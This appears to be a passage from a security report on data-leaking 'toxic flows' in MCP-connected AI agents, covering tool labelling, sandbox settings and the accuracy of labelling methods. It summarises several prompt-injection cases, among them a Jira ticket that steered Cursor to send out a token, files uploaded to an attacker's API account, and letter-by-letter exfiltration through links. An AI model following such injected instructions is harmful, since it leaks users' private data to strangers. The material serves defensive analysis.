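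A larger omission is that the census counted published servers, not the tools that people's agents have. The paper mentions that some host applications include command execution, but built-in shells, such as those in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, don't appear in any server list. A census of agents in use would therefore find many more tools that fill all three roles than a census of servers, although the proportion can't be calculated from these figures.

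Zenity Labs, another security company, showed in August 2025 that one connected server can be enough for an attack. The attack targeted a Cursor user who had connected a server for Jira, a system for tracking work. Some companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets, so an outsider can create one. According to Willison's account, the planted ticket contained instructions to find a "rotten apple" in the code, meaning a string that began like an access token, and include it in a web request. Cursor's agent received the instructions through the Jira server and could search the code and make the request with its own tools.

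### The same shell with different settings

A built-in shell's roles vary between products, and even between installations of the same product. The defaults below come from the vendors' documentation as of October 2026.

Claude Code's sandbox, in which the operating system limits what shell commands can reach, is off by default. With it off, the shell can read and send whatever the user's account can, subject to permission checks. *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, therefore rates the default as meeting all three conditions. However, in auto mode, the default for new sessions on most plans since August 2026, a classifier checks the model's commands before they run. With the sandbox on, commands can still read most of the computer, including credential files, but each new network domain needs approval.

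Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a mode that sandboxes shell commands when possible. By default, those commands can read files outside the project. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added an option to restrict this. The default list of permitted domains includes GitHub and several file-storage services, where an attacker could have an account. Another mode, Run Everything, has no sandbox.

Codex's local version starts with network access off and asks for approval before running a command that needs it, so its shell can read private files but can't send them without approval. The user can turn the network on with one line in the configuration file, and connections are then unrestricted unless the user also enables the network proxy. A scanner therefore has to check the user's configuration, not just the tool's name or default settings, to determine whether the shell is a sink.

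### What can reduce the roles

Disconnecting the mail server doesn't stop a flow that runs entirely through the shell. The user has to change the shell itself, and can do so in three ways.

One option is to replace the shell with narrower tools. The user then has to split them among separate agents, as with the eight tools earlier, or leave some out. The narrower tools can also combine to do what a shell does. For example, an agent with one tool that writes files and another that only runs the project's tests can run any code if it can edit the tests. Anthropic's documentation warns of the same problem with commands that a user exempts from the sandbox, since Claude could write a script and then run it outside.

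Another option is to keep the shell and confine it with network and file rules. Rules about the command text are weaker, because it is hard to tell what a complicated script will do by reading it. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for another code editor, gives this reason for using the operating system's limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that both network and file limits are necessary, because a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys if the network were unrestricted, or escape the sandbox and regain network access if files were.

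Network rules protect best against theft, because they remove the sink. File rules can hide credentials, but the agent still has to read the project it is working on, which may also be confidential. The weak point of a network rule is its list of permitted domains. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, limited outbound traffic to a short list that included Anthropic's own API. Willison reports that PromptArmor gave the agent an attacker's API key and had it upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's sandbox documentation warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can also allow data theft. Finer rules can help. For example, Docker's sandboxes can match the method, path and query of a web request, so a user can permit downloads from a service but not uploads.

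A rule for one tool may not apply to another. Antigravity's file restriction did not cover its shell. The reverse happens in Claude Code, where hiding a file from sandboxed commands doesn't hide it from the built-in Read tool, and the list of allowed domains doesn't limit the WebFetch tool. Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore suggests running the whole process in a container or virtual machine when shell commands, built-in tools and MCP servers all need the same boundary. Anthropic also notes in its guide to these environments that any of them that allows outbound traffic can still leak what the agent can read.

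The third way is to restrict the tool's arguments. Claude's web_fetch tool may open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, so an injected instruction can't make the model add private data to an address of the attacker's choice. Until July 2026, though, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links. The sequence of visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had in its memory of earlier conversations. Each request conveys one letter, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so a ten-letter name takes only ten requests. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following those links.

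### Is the warning worth giving?

A warning about the shell may seem uninformative, because anyone who installs a coding agent knows that it can run commands. The warning also appears for almost every coding agent with an unrestricted shell. Once a scanner has counted such a shell, its result stays the same whatever other tools the user adds or removes, and people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

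The objection holds for a bare yes-or-no verdict, but users who know that an agent can run commands may not know that a stranger's bug report can choose which commands it runs. They may also not know whether their shell can read credential files or reach the network, because this varies by product and can change with one line of configuration. Users could act on a warning that named the relevant setting.

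A scanner could also report the shell once, then repeat the analysis as if the user had confined it. For the nine tools here, the first analysis would report only the shell. The second would report the eight combinations found earlier, such as read_mail with send_mail, which confining the shell would not remove.

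## Should labels attach to tools, arguments, resources or data?

The pair read_mail and send_mail triggers a warning because send_mail can write to anyone. If the company's mail server blocks all messages from the agent to outside addresses, a stranger can still give the agent instructions by email, but the agent can no longer email the stranger back. The warning still appears because the label "outbound sink" covers every message send_mail could send. A finer label would apply to only some calls.

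### Four levels of label

Labels can attach at four levels, which differ in what the labeller has to know and in when that information exists.

| Level | Example of a label | What the labeller has to know | When the information exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | send_mail is a sink | everything the tool can do | before any call |
| Argument | send_mail is a sink if the recipient is outside the company | the recipient, URL or path in this call | when the model writes the call |
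| Resource | this repository is public | who can read it and who can write to it | when the call runs |
| Data | a stranger wrote this bug report | the author and secrecy of each item | when the result comes back |

Arguments and resources are easy to mix up. When the agent calls get_file_contents, one argument names a repository, but the name doesn't show whether strangers can read the repository. That depends on a setting its owner can change at any time. An email address, however, shows whether it belongs to the company's domain.

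Data labels matter when a single call returns both trusted and untrusted data. If list_issues returns ten bug reports, maintainers may have written nine and a stranger the tenth. A label on the tool, its arguments or the repository can't separate the stranger's report from the others.

The tool-level label follows from the finer ones. Let A(*t*) be the set of calls that tool *t* can make in a given configuration. The tool belongs to S if at least one call in A(*t*) can send data somewhere an attacker can read it. Likewise, it belongs to U or P if at least one call meets the condition for that role. A limit removes calls from A(*t*), so it can remove a tool's roles but can't add any.

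### The eight tools with limits

With labels on whole tools, the eight-tool example had 24 possible combinations of a source, a private-data holder and a sink. Suppose the user now adds four limits, one at a time.

| Limit added | U | P | S | Role assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| list_issues returns only trusted authors' reports | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| get_file_contents opens only public repositories | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
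| send_mail writes only to the user's own domain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| create_pull_request works only on private repositories | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting get_file_contents to public repositories removes only one of its two labels. The tool can no longer fetch private data, but it remains a source because a public repository may well contain a stranger's text. Restricting it instead to private repositories that only trusted people can change would remove the source label and keep the private-data label. With the first and third limits also in place, that would again leave 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 assignments.

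Applying the three limits leaves six assignments, which amount to three distinct attacks, all ending in a public pull request. An attacker can send an email that instructs the agent to copy other messages into the pull request, which takes only read_mail and create_pull_request. An attacker can also use a web page, or a file in a public repository, to instruct the agent to copy a document from the user's computer.

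The fourth limit removes the last sink and with it every toxic flow. The two limits on sinks would have been enough by themselves, since 4 × 3 × 0 = 0, while the two limits on reading would have left 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 assignments. Someone with little time to write limits should therefore start with the role that has the fewest tools, which here is the sink.

The count of zero also depends on how fetch is labeled. If fetch counts as a sink, it remains after all four limits, and the count is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The user would then need a fifth limit, on the addresses that fetch may open.

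Each limit also relies on an assumption about the world outside the agent. A limit to "the user's own domain" keeps strangers out if the domain belongs to a company, but not if it is gmail.com. Even a company domain may contain a mailing list with outside members. A private repository may have outside collaborators, and a trusted maintainer may paste a stranger's bug report into a new issue. The limits also prevent this agent from reading private code on GitHub or proposing changes to a public project. But any one of the three GitHub limits would have stopped the Pacman attack.

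### Stating a limit and enforcing it

Leaving out a tool is the easiest limit to state. GitHub (2025) describes a configuration for its MCP server that can list which tools to offer, for instance only get_file_contents and issue_read. A scanner that requests the server's tool list then gets only those tools, so it needs no special rule.

The limit on send_mail is nearly as simple, because a file can state the permitted domain and any program that handles the call can compare the recipient with it. That program might be the host application, the mail server's MCP interface or a gateway that inspects traffic between the agent and its servers. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) added lists of permitted destinations, checks on sensitive arguments and better logging to three test servers, for email, documents and cryptocurrency. The changes took an average of 27 lines of code per server.

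A file can contain the rules for the GitHub limits, but the facts needed to apply them are on GitHub. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on repository chores such as sorting bug reports. According to GitHub's documentation, a workflow file can set `allowed-repos` to "public" and `min-integrity` to "approved", which covers two of the four limits in the example. A gateway then checks each returned item and removes those below the integrity threshold before they reach the model. It ranks an item by its author's relationship to the repository and by whether a maintainer has merged it. By default, anything from an owner, member or collaborator counts as approved.

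Everything in a private repository counts as approved, whoever wrote it. That is a reasonable shortcut if only colleagues can write there. But if a company's software turned customers' emails into issues in a private repository, the customers' text would count as approved too.

GitHub's MCP server has a similar setting called lockdown mode. When the user switches it on, the server withholds public-repository content from authors who lack push access (permission to change the project's files). A request for a single issue by such an author returns an error, while some other tools omit untrusted items from their results.

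Limits on resources also help when an agent has to read strangers' text. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a software vendor's guide, describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed on 6 July 2026. In the attack, a public issue steered a workflow that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. The guide recommends confining the agent to the current repository. A workflow that sorts strangers' bug reports has to read them, but it rarely needs a second repository. If the current repository is public, an agent confined to it has nothing private on GitHub to leak. If a workflow file sets `min-integrity` but omits `allowed-repos`, the agent is allowed by default to use every repository its access token can reach.

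GitHub's gateway was less complete on the outbound side. Its README describes a policy that lets an output server accept writes only from agents with matching secrecy labels. But GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the system tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop it from going to unauthorised destinations. For the fourth limit, a user could instead give the agent an access token that can write only to chosen private repositories, so that GitHub refuses writes anywhere else.

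GitHub's push protection checks the outbound data itself. It is on by default in public repositories and keeps tokens, keys and other credentials out of actions taken through the MCP server, such as creating an issue. It detects only secrets of that kind, so it would have let through the salary and the plan to move to South America in the Pacman leak.

A hijacked agent must not be able to reach the program that enforces a limit. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a gateway that runs in a separate container for that reason. An instruction in a tool's description to write only to colleagues does not limit what the tool can do, and Hao and Tan class policy written into descriptions as a pitfall. A scanner should therefore remove a role from a tool only if it can find the limit in the configuration and can establish that a program outside the model enforces it.

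### Errors from labelling whole tools

Coarse labels cause warnings about harmless uses. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, describe a server that reads local financial reports. Their scanner, mcp-sec-audit, looks for telltale keywords in the code and tool descriptions. It rates the file reading as high risk and recommends limiting which folder the server can see. The advice is sensible, but the user would follow it in the settings of the server's container. The code would still contain the same keywords, so a second static scan would presumably give the same rating.

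Hao and Tan met this problem when they scored their servers before and after adding controls. Their exposure score adds up a server's source and sink roles, its high-risk parameters and similar features, with weights that the researchers chose. For the email server it was 14 both before and after, because the server could still read and send mail. They therefore calculate a second figure, control coverage, which is the share of the exposure that explicit controls cover. The residual risk is

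exposure × (1 − control coverage).

For the email server, coverage rose from 0.25 to 0.70, so the residual risk fell from 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 to 14 × 0.30 = 4.2. The size of the fall depends on the weights and is a poor measure of how many attacks would fail. The document server's residual risk also fell, but the success rate of the researchers' attacks on it rose from 8.3% to 25% after the changes. They ran only a few dozen tests on that server, but the result shows that a lower score doesn't guarantee a safer agent.

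The opposite error is to call a tool safe when one argument makes it dangerous. In the eight-tool example, write_file has no role because it only saves files on the user's computer. If the path leads to a folder synchronised with a public website, the same tool publishes whatever the agent writes. The fetch tool has no private-data label, but it can return private data when given an internal address. Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft on MCP security cites public reports of this flaw in a URL-fetching server from the protocol's own collection. Security engineers call it server-side request forgery, because an outsider uses the server to make requests they could not make directly.

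An experiment by Hao and Tan shows that the safety of a tool call can depend on one argument. They hid the name of an attacker's Microsoft Teams channel in an image attached to a message. With the original server, the agent read the name from the image and posted to that channel in all five runs. With the hardened server, it still read the image and posted a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker's channel. The posting tool was the same in both sets of runs, so a single label on the tool would be wrong for one of them. The test involved only ten runs and one small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

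### Labels on parameters

Hao and Tan record their labels in a "semantic bill of materials". An ordinary software bill of materials lists a product's components, and theirs adds each tool's description, its schema, its role as a source or sink, and the checks that protect it. They assign the source and sink roles to whole tools, and label individual parameters "high-risk" if they hold values such as recipients, channels, URLs or wallet addresses. A reviewer has to combine the two labels to see that send_mail is a sink through its recipient field rather than its subject line.

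The researchers removed some entries and reran their checks to see which ones matter. Using the schemas alone, the checks found none of 12 known pitfalls. A schema can show that a field accepts any text, but not that the text decides where data goes. With the full set of labels and the record of controls, the checks found all 12 but also raised nine false alarms, a precision of 57%. The test covered four kinds of pitfall on three original and three hardened servers, for 24 cases. If the 12 real pitfalls were those built into the original servers, as seems likely from the counts, then all nine false alarms came from the hardened ones. That would mean the checks detect dangerous fields well but often miss existing protections. The same researchers built the servers and wrote the rules, so results on other people's servers could well be worse.

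*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assigns a security type to each parameter and each piece of data as well as to the tool, but it works from the record of a running agent.

A system can reduce errors without finer labels by observing which tools the agent has actually used. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts fixed labels on whole agents, tools and databases, and applies rules to the path a run has taken. No attack in the paper's benchmark tests succeeded, and the protected agent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one.

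### Labels on results in the Model Context Protocol

MCP's current tool annotations describe a tool as a whole. Two Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), which contributors submit to change MCP, would allow finer-grained annotations.

SEP-1913, which Sam Morrow of GitHub drafted in November 2025 and developed with a colleague from OpenAI, would let a server label the result of each call. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* page, the labels would mark data as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. Each item in a mixed result could have its own labels, so a server returning ten bug reports could mark the one that a stranger wrote.

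The labels would also follow the data into later calls. A March post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes the rule that sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. The rule is cautious, but the labels lose much of their precision once the model reads the data, because one private item among fifty marks everything the agent does for the rest of the session. Labels on single items therefore help most when a program uses them to remove items before the model reads them, as GitHub's gateway does.

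SEP-1862, called tool resolution, would let a client get annotations for a particular call, based on its arguments, before running it. For example, if a file tool can either read or delete depending on an argument, its developer currently has to annotate it for the worse case. With tool resolution, the server could label a call that only reads as read-only.

Neither proposal was part of the protocol by late November 2026. In May, the interest group on tool annotations still listed both as drafts, according to Model Context Protocol. The July release candidate created a way for experimental additions to become official extensions, but its two extensions were for user interfaces and for a feature called Tasks (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A 28 November copy of Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists no final or accepted entries on trust, sensitivity or tool resolution. By contrast,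 an Events Extension dated 5 October was already final.

A developer known as kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, offered an experimental Python library for SEP-1913 with labels for health records, financial data and credentials. It was still waiting for approval in April. The interest group's repository for such experiments, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), held only 37 kilobytes in June.

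In November, Model Context Protocol's page for the group still listed three basic questions as open: whether results should carry labels, whether annotations should be able to change between calls, and whether a few well-defined hints would be better than a large vocabulary. It left labels on resources to separate work. In March, the Model Context Protocol project had suggested one reason to hesitate, which was that a proposal that is useful only when its labels are true needs a guarantee, and guarantees belong in the authorisation system or the program that runs the agent. By that standard, result labels from an unknown server are a weak basis for blocking a leak.

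An organisation that runs both the server and the client can already use its own secrecy labels. The November 2025 specification from the Model Context Protocol (2025) allows optional annotations and a free-form metadata field on resources embedded in a tool's result. The organisation could put its labels in that field and have its own client read them, though off-the-shelf clients would ignore them.

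### What precision costs

Labelling eight tools for three roles takes 24 yes-or-no answers. If each tool had three arguments, labelling every argument would take 72, and many of the answers would be "it depends on the value". Labelling data requires a program that understands each service. GitHub's program can judge an issue's author because it was written for GitHub, and GitHub Next explains that adding Jira would require a new labelling component. Data labels also need more settings. GitHub's reference for integrity filtering lists 11 fields, including ones for trusted and blocked users, labels that promote or demote an issue, and emoji reactions that do the same.

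A static scan can't use most of this detail, because it runs before the model has written any arguments. It can identify that send_mail has a recipient field, but not which address the agent will put there. It has to assume the worst call the configuration permits, so argument labels make it more accurate only where the configuration also limits the argument's values. Labels help even less with a shell, whose single argument can contain a whole program.

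Facts about resources can also change while the configuration stays the same. An owner can make a private repository public or give a new contributor push access. Checking GitHub before every call gives a program the current answer but slows it down, so developers store and reuse answers. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* page describes how this went wrong in the lockdown mode of GitHub's MCP server when one installation served several users at once. The server stored each repository's visibility and list of trusted authors as seen with the first user's access token, then reused them for later users. It could therefore treat an untrusted author as trusted and let injected text through.

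A static scan has the same weakness over a longer period. Suppose a scan on Monday finds no toxic flow among the eight tools because create_pull_request can reach only three named private repositories. If someone makes one of them public on Tuesday, the agent has a sink again, even though its configuration has not changed.

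## How accurately can people and software label tools?

The counts in the eight-tool example assumed correct labels. A scan that misses the sink role of send_mail and create_pull_request will clear a configuration that can leak a salary file, while one that labels every tool a sink will warn almost everyone. Labels can come from the server's author, keyword rules, a language model that reads tool descriptions, or human reviewers. Published accuracy figures for models and reviewers are high, but most of them measure how well a labeller interprets a description, and several facts that determine a tool's role don't appear in its description.

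### Hints from the server's author

A tool's author knows its code and is in the best position to label it. Ji and colleagues, who built SEAgent to control the paths an agent's calls may take, would ideally have developers or service providers do the labeling. The Model Context Protocol lets authors add such labels as tool annotations. Setting readOnlyHint to true declares that the tool doesn't modify its environment. Setting openWorldHint to true declares that it deals with an open-ended range of outside parties, as a web search does, rather than with a closed domain such as the agent's own notes.

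Neither hint corresponds to a role. A read-only tool can still be a sink, as fetch is. An open-world tool may be a source, a sink or both. No standard annotation covers private data, so a scanner has to find the tools that hold it some other way. An honest developer could also annotate read_mail as open-world or not, because the tool opens only one person's mailbox but returns mail from strangers.

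Annotations are optional, and the protocol's defaults are cautious, so a tool without annotations counts as open-world and not read-only. If none of the eight tools had annotations and a scanner treated every open-world tool as both a source and a sink, U and S would each have eight members. With the same three private-data holders, the number of role assignments would rise from 24 to 8 × 3 × 8 = 192. Errors that hide a source or sink do more harm. If the mail and GitHub servers set openWorldHint to false on send_mail and create_pull_request, a scanner that relied on those hints would find no sink and report nothing.

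A client has no way to verify a hint, so the protocol's November 2025 specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A scanner can still use an unknown author's hints to add roles to a tool, but never to remove them, since few authors benefit from making their own tools look more dangerous. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a trusted supplier provides the tools. That assumption suits a company's internal toolkit better than a laptop whose owner installs servers from a public registry.

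Labelling also takes developers' time. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents a program that traces an attack on an agent application back to the function call that let the malicious text in. A developer has to mark which functions deal with external sources, such as web pages, and which deal with internal ones, such as the agent's memory. In GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, a developer would have to examine 353 of 607 functions to assign 41 labels.

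### Keyword rules

A program can label tools by searching for keywords, as Huang and colleagues' scanner does. A rule that treats every tool with "send" in its description as a sink takes little compute and is easy to inspect. But it would wrongly flag a tool that sends a notification to the user's own screen, and it would miss one that "creates a shared document".

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often similar rules are right, although the rules in that study look for security weaknesses rather than roles. The study's scanner applied 31 text patterns, in eight classes, to the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. The patterns are more selective than plain keywords. For example, a description that contains the warning "never treat this as an instruction" does not trigger the rule for hidden instructions. One person then checked 294 of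 the findings, 42 from each of the seven classes that produced any, and judged 165 (56%) correct.

Accuracy varied widely between classes. The rule for software dependencies without a fixed version was right 93% of the time, because a single line of text is enough to check. The rule for command injection was right only 17% of the time, because such a finding is true only if an outsider's text can reach a shell, which depends on the rest of the program. A tool's role also depends on how it is used. The rules missed little, since only two of 120 files without a finding contained a real problem. But those files contain code, in which dangerous functions have fixed names. A word list applied to tool descriptions could miss more, because a developer can describe a sink without using any word on the list.

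Cai and colleagues point out that names can mislead even in code, since a function called load may read a web page in one application and a knowledge-base file in another. Their program therefore follows data through the source code and applies a dozen rules about which information sources each function reads or writes. Across five applications, it sorted functions into four groups with a precision of 70% to 88%. These groups describe what a function is for and do not match the three roles. Still, the result suggests that rules based on tracing data work better than rules that only match words, and a scanner can't trace data if it has only a server's tool list.

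### A model that reads descriptions

The largest test of a model as a labeller is the census by Zhao and colleagues, which found few tools with all three roles. Their system, MCP-SEC, collected 1,360 servers from two public directories and one open-source list, taking only those that a user can start with a single standard command. A program retrieved each server's tool list, for 12,230 tools in total. A language model then received each server's tools together, with their names, descriptions and input schemas. For each tool, the model wrote a summary, gave its reasoning, and assigned any of the three roles that applied.

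Three reviewers checked the model's output, and the majority decided each label. The researchers treated these decisions as correct when scoring the model. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reviewers accepted. Recall is the share of the reviewers' final labels that the model had found. The table gives both for the description stage and for a later stage in which a model read logs of actual tool calls.

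| Role | Precision, from descriptions | Recall, from descriptions | Precision, from logs | Recall, from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted source | 86.5% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Private-data holder | 85.4% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Outbound sink | 81.1% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 98.9% |
| All roles | 85.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 98.8% |

When the model labeled tools from their descriptions, it wrongly added far more roles than it missed. For a security scan, wrongly adding a role is better than missing one. The model did worst on sinks, where the reviewers rejected nearly one label in five.

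The scores are probably too high because the reviewers could see the model's answers. Their form showed each tool's description next to the model's summary, reasoning and verdict, and they marked the verdict right or wrong. They took 21 seconds per tool on average, from about 10 for a simple tool to 50 or 60 for a complicated one. At that speed, a reviewer can easily reject an absurd label, but noticing that the model left out a role takes more thought, so the 98% recall is less reliable than the 85.5% precision.

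The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Zhao and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, a measure of agreement among several raters that discounts the agreement chance would produce. If *A* is the observed rate at which pairs of raters agree and *C* is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Zhao and colleagues call a kappa of 0.72 substantial agreement. Suppose it applied to the yes-or-no question of whether a tool has any role. MCP-SEC flagged about 46% of the tools, so two raters guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, and *A* would be 0.50 + 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.86. Three reviewers either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. If *u* is the share of tools on which all three agree, then *u* + (1 − *u*)/3 = 0.86, so *u* is about 0.79. On these assumptions, the reviewers split on roughly one tool in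 five, even though all three had read the same suggested answer.

Some published labels look wrong. In a table of the ten servers with the most risky tools, nine tools of a Hacker News server appear as sinks and none as sources. But the text describes the server as having many ingestion tools, as one would expect of a program for reading a public discussion site. The number may be in the wrong column. If so, nine of the census's 190 confirmed sinks are not sinks.

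### From 5,666 flagged tools to 1,062 confirmed ones

After the description stage, 5,666 tools had at least one role, apparently counting the reviewers' corrections. Zhao and colleagues then tested whether each tool could perform its labelled roles. For each label, MCP-SEC generated a request that named the tool, and a program that imitates a keyboard and mouse typed it into Cursor. Where possible, the researchers planted recognisable text for a source to fetch or a fake secret for a private-data holder to read. A model read the chat logs, and three reviewers again checked its conclusions. This step confirmed 1,062 tools, or 19% of those flagged.

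The other 81% of labels were unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong, because some tools couldn't be tested properly. About 30% of servers needed accounts that were out of reach, in some cases because the service required a credit card or a company login. Others needed a database, a desktop application or a cluster of machines, and several would not run reliably even with the correct setup. The paper doesn't separate the 4,604 unconfirmed tools into those that failed a test and those that never had a proper one.

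Missing accounts alone probably can't explain the gap. If the flagged tools were spread evenly over the servers, about 3,970 would have been on servers the researchers could register for, and 1,062 is still only 27% of that. But the even spread is doubtful, because servers that need an account tend to handle mail, chat and company records. Among 54 servers for communication and email, the tests confirmed a sink on 20, a private-data holder on nine and an untrusted source on only three. Reading other people's messages is a large part of what such servers do, so the count of three reflects the difficulty of testing them more than their safety.

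The confirmation step also can't find tools that the labeling missed, because it ran only labeled tools and skipped the 6,564 without a label. The 1,062 figure is best read as a minimum. The 5,666 figure is closer to what a scan of descriptions would report to users, and the true number of tools with a role probably lies between the two.

### How label errors combine

A toxic flow depends on three labels, and an error in any one of them can make it false. Take one tool that the model has flagged as a source, one that it has flagged as a holder and one that it has flagged as a sink. If the errors are independent, all three labels are correct with probability

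0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811 ≈ 0.60.

About four in ten of the paths in a report would be false, even though each label is right more than 80% of the time.

A warning about a whole configuration is more reliable, because it claims only that at least one path exists. In the eight-tool example, 23 of the 24 paths could be wrong and the remaining one would still let an attacker steal data. The warning is false only if every flagged tool in some role is mislabelled. With four flagged sources, three flagged holders and two flagged sinks, the probability that each role has at least one real member is

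(1 − 0.135⁴) × (1 − 0.146³) × (1 − 0.189²) ≈ 0.96.

The 24 paths are not independent, because all of them end at one of the same two sinks. Treating them as independent would make the warning seem almost certain. Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from the labels on those two sinks, and if the configuration had only one flagged sink, the probability would fall to about 0.81. Checking labels by hand, like writing limits, should therefore start with the role that has the fewest tools.

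Assuming that labeling errors are independent is also optimistic. A model that labels every tool with a web address among its arguments as a sink will make the same mistake several times in one configuration. In the extreme case, where all the labels for a role are right or wrong together, extra tools provide no protection against errors and the probability for the configuration drops back to 0.60. The result depends even more on what counts as a correct label. If every label that MCP-SEC failed to confirm were wrong, each label would be right only 19% of the time, and the same formula would give a probability of about 9%. That is far too pessimistic, because many tests could not run, but it shows that the 96% depends on accepting the reviewers' reading of descriptions as the truth.

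The same arithmetic applies to missed flows. The model finds all three members of a real path with probability 0.992 × 0.958 × 0.996, or about 95%. When each role has only one real member, the scan would miss about one dangerous configuration in 20, and more if the reviewers' form inflated the recall figures, as it may have.

### People who label independently

Ji and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. Human annotators and OpenAI's o1 model separately read the descriptions, inputs and outputs of 80 tools from InjecAgent, a set of test cases for prompt injection, and assigned each tool five attributes. Two of these correspond closely to roles. "Integrity" records whether the output may contain malicious text, and "privacy" records whether it may contain personal data. The other three are the kind of action, the operation's target (local, external or physical) and its sensitivity.

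Ji and colleagues measured agreement between the model and the annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is similar to the statistic above but for two raters. It was 1.00 for the target, 0.92 for integrity, 0.89 for the action, 0.87 for privacy and 0.77 for sensitivity. For an attribute with two possible values, a kappa of 0.87 means that the model and the annotators differed on at most about five of the 80 tools. The overall kappa of 0.95 is higher than the five attributes' average of 0.89. They probably pooled all the labels, which raises kappa by lowering the agreement expected by chance.

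These numbers measure agreement, not error rates. Both sides read the same text, so a misleading description would lead both to the same wrong label and raise the agreement. The study also gives no direct score for sinks, because SEAgent has no attribute for a tool that can carry data to an attacker. Its rule against stealing data by email names the mail-sending tool instead.

A small labelling error can weaken a defence. The annotators rated the sensitivity of a tool that navigates a web browser to an address as "moderate", but the model rated it "low". SEAgent's main rule against indirect injection blocks only operations of moderate or high sensitivity, so the model's label would have exempted the browser, which is a possible sink. The researchers corrected labels by hand before testing their defence, and their result that no attack succeeded depends on those corrections.

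Cai and colleagues measured how a model's help affects people's accuracy in labelling functions. Four participants read the source code of five agent applications and labelled functions as dealing with external sources, internal sources or neither. Each worked for ten minutes alone and for ten minutes with a report in which a model proposed labels, explained them and pointed to the relevant code. The researchers varied the order and gave each person different functions in the two tests. They published the accuracy with the report and the gain in percentage points, and subtracting the gain gives the accuracy without the report.

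| Knowledge of agents | Knowledge of Python | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | medium | 38.5% | 88.9% |
| medium | low | 60.0% | 92.9% |
| high | high | 70.0% | 92.1% |
| low | high | 91.7% | 100% |

All four also worked faster with the report, by 15% to 75%. The most notable result is the 70% for the participant who knew both agents and Python well. Experts working quickly without help are not a reliable standard, at least on unfamiliar code. With only four people and ten minutes per test, the size of the gains is uncertain, but all four people improved.

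This affects how to interpret the reviewers' labels in the MCP census. Showing people a model's reasoning seems to improve their labels, but it is a poor way to measure the model's accuracy. For that, researchers would need a second group to label a sample of tools without seeing any suggestions. The participants in the Cai study also had the source code, whereas the census reviewers had only descriptions.

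### What a description leaves out

Even a better reader can't recover information that isn't in the text, such as what the code does. A tool that adds two numbers may also upload them to its author, and nothing in its name or schema would reveal this. MCP-SEC's tests would miss the upload too, because they examine chat logs, which contain the arguments the agent sent and the answer it got back but not any other connection the server made. Reading the source code helps when it is available, but Kraishan could fetch code for only 66% of the 21,643 servers in the registry. When a server runs on its operator's own machines, the published code may differ from the code that answers the calls.

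Tool descriptions also seldom make clear who can write to the underlying resource. In one of SEAgent's tests, the system wrongly blocked only two harmless tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia through a tool labelled "unfiltered" before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that in real use an operator could prevent such false alarms by labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. But almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the original label was correct, and changing it would hide a real path for an attacker. An operator who accepts this risk should record that decision separately and keep the label.

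It is even harder to judge from a tool's description whether the description is honest. Kraishan's patterns for hidden instructions matched none of the 14,353 servers, which puts the rate of crude tool poisoning in the registry below about 0.03%. This suggests that copies of the published attacks are rare there, but, as Kraishan acknowledges, it doesn't rule out disguised instructions. Pattern matching also can't catch a description that merely leaves something out, because there is no suspicious text to match. Toxic-flow analysis was designed to find dangerous combinations of honest servers, and for those, reading the descriptions is a reasonable start. If a server's description is dishonest, labels based on it can be wrong.

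### Labels that go out of date

Even a correct label applies only to the version that someone examined. Kraishan's census, dated September 2026, compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination behind them changed. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

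The 8,900 servers are 41% of the registry, so the silent changes affect about one registered server in six. Most of these changes are rewritten descriptions, and a corrected typing error counts as much as a new capability, so the census overstates how often a role changes. It also misses some role changes because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A server could add a sending tool between two versions, and the registry would have no record of it.

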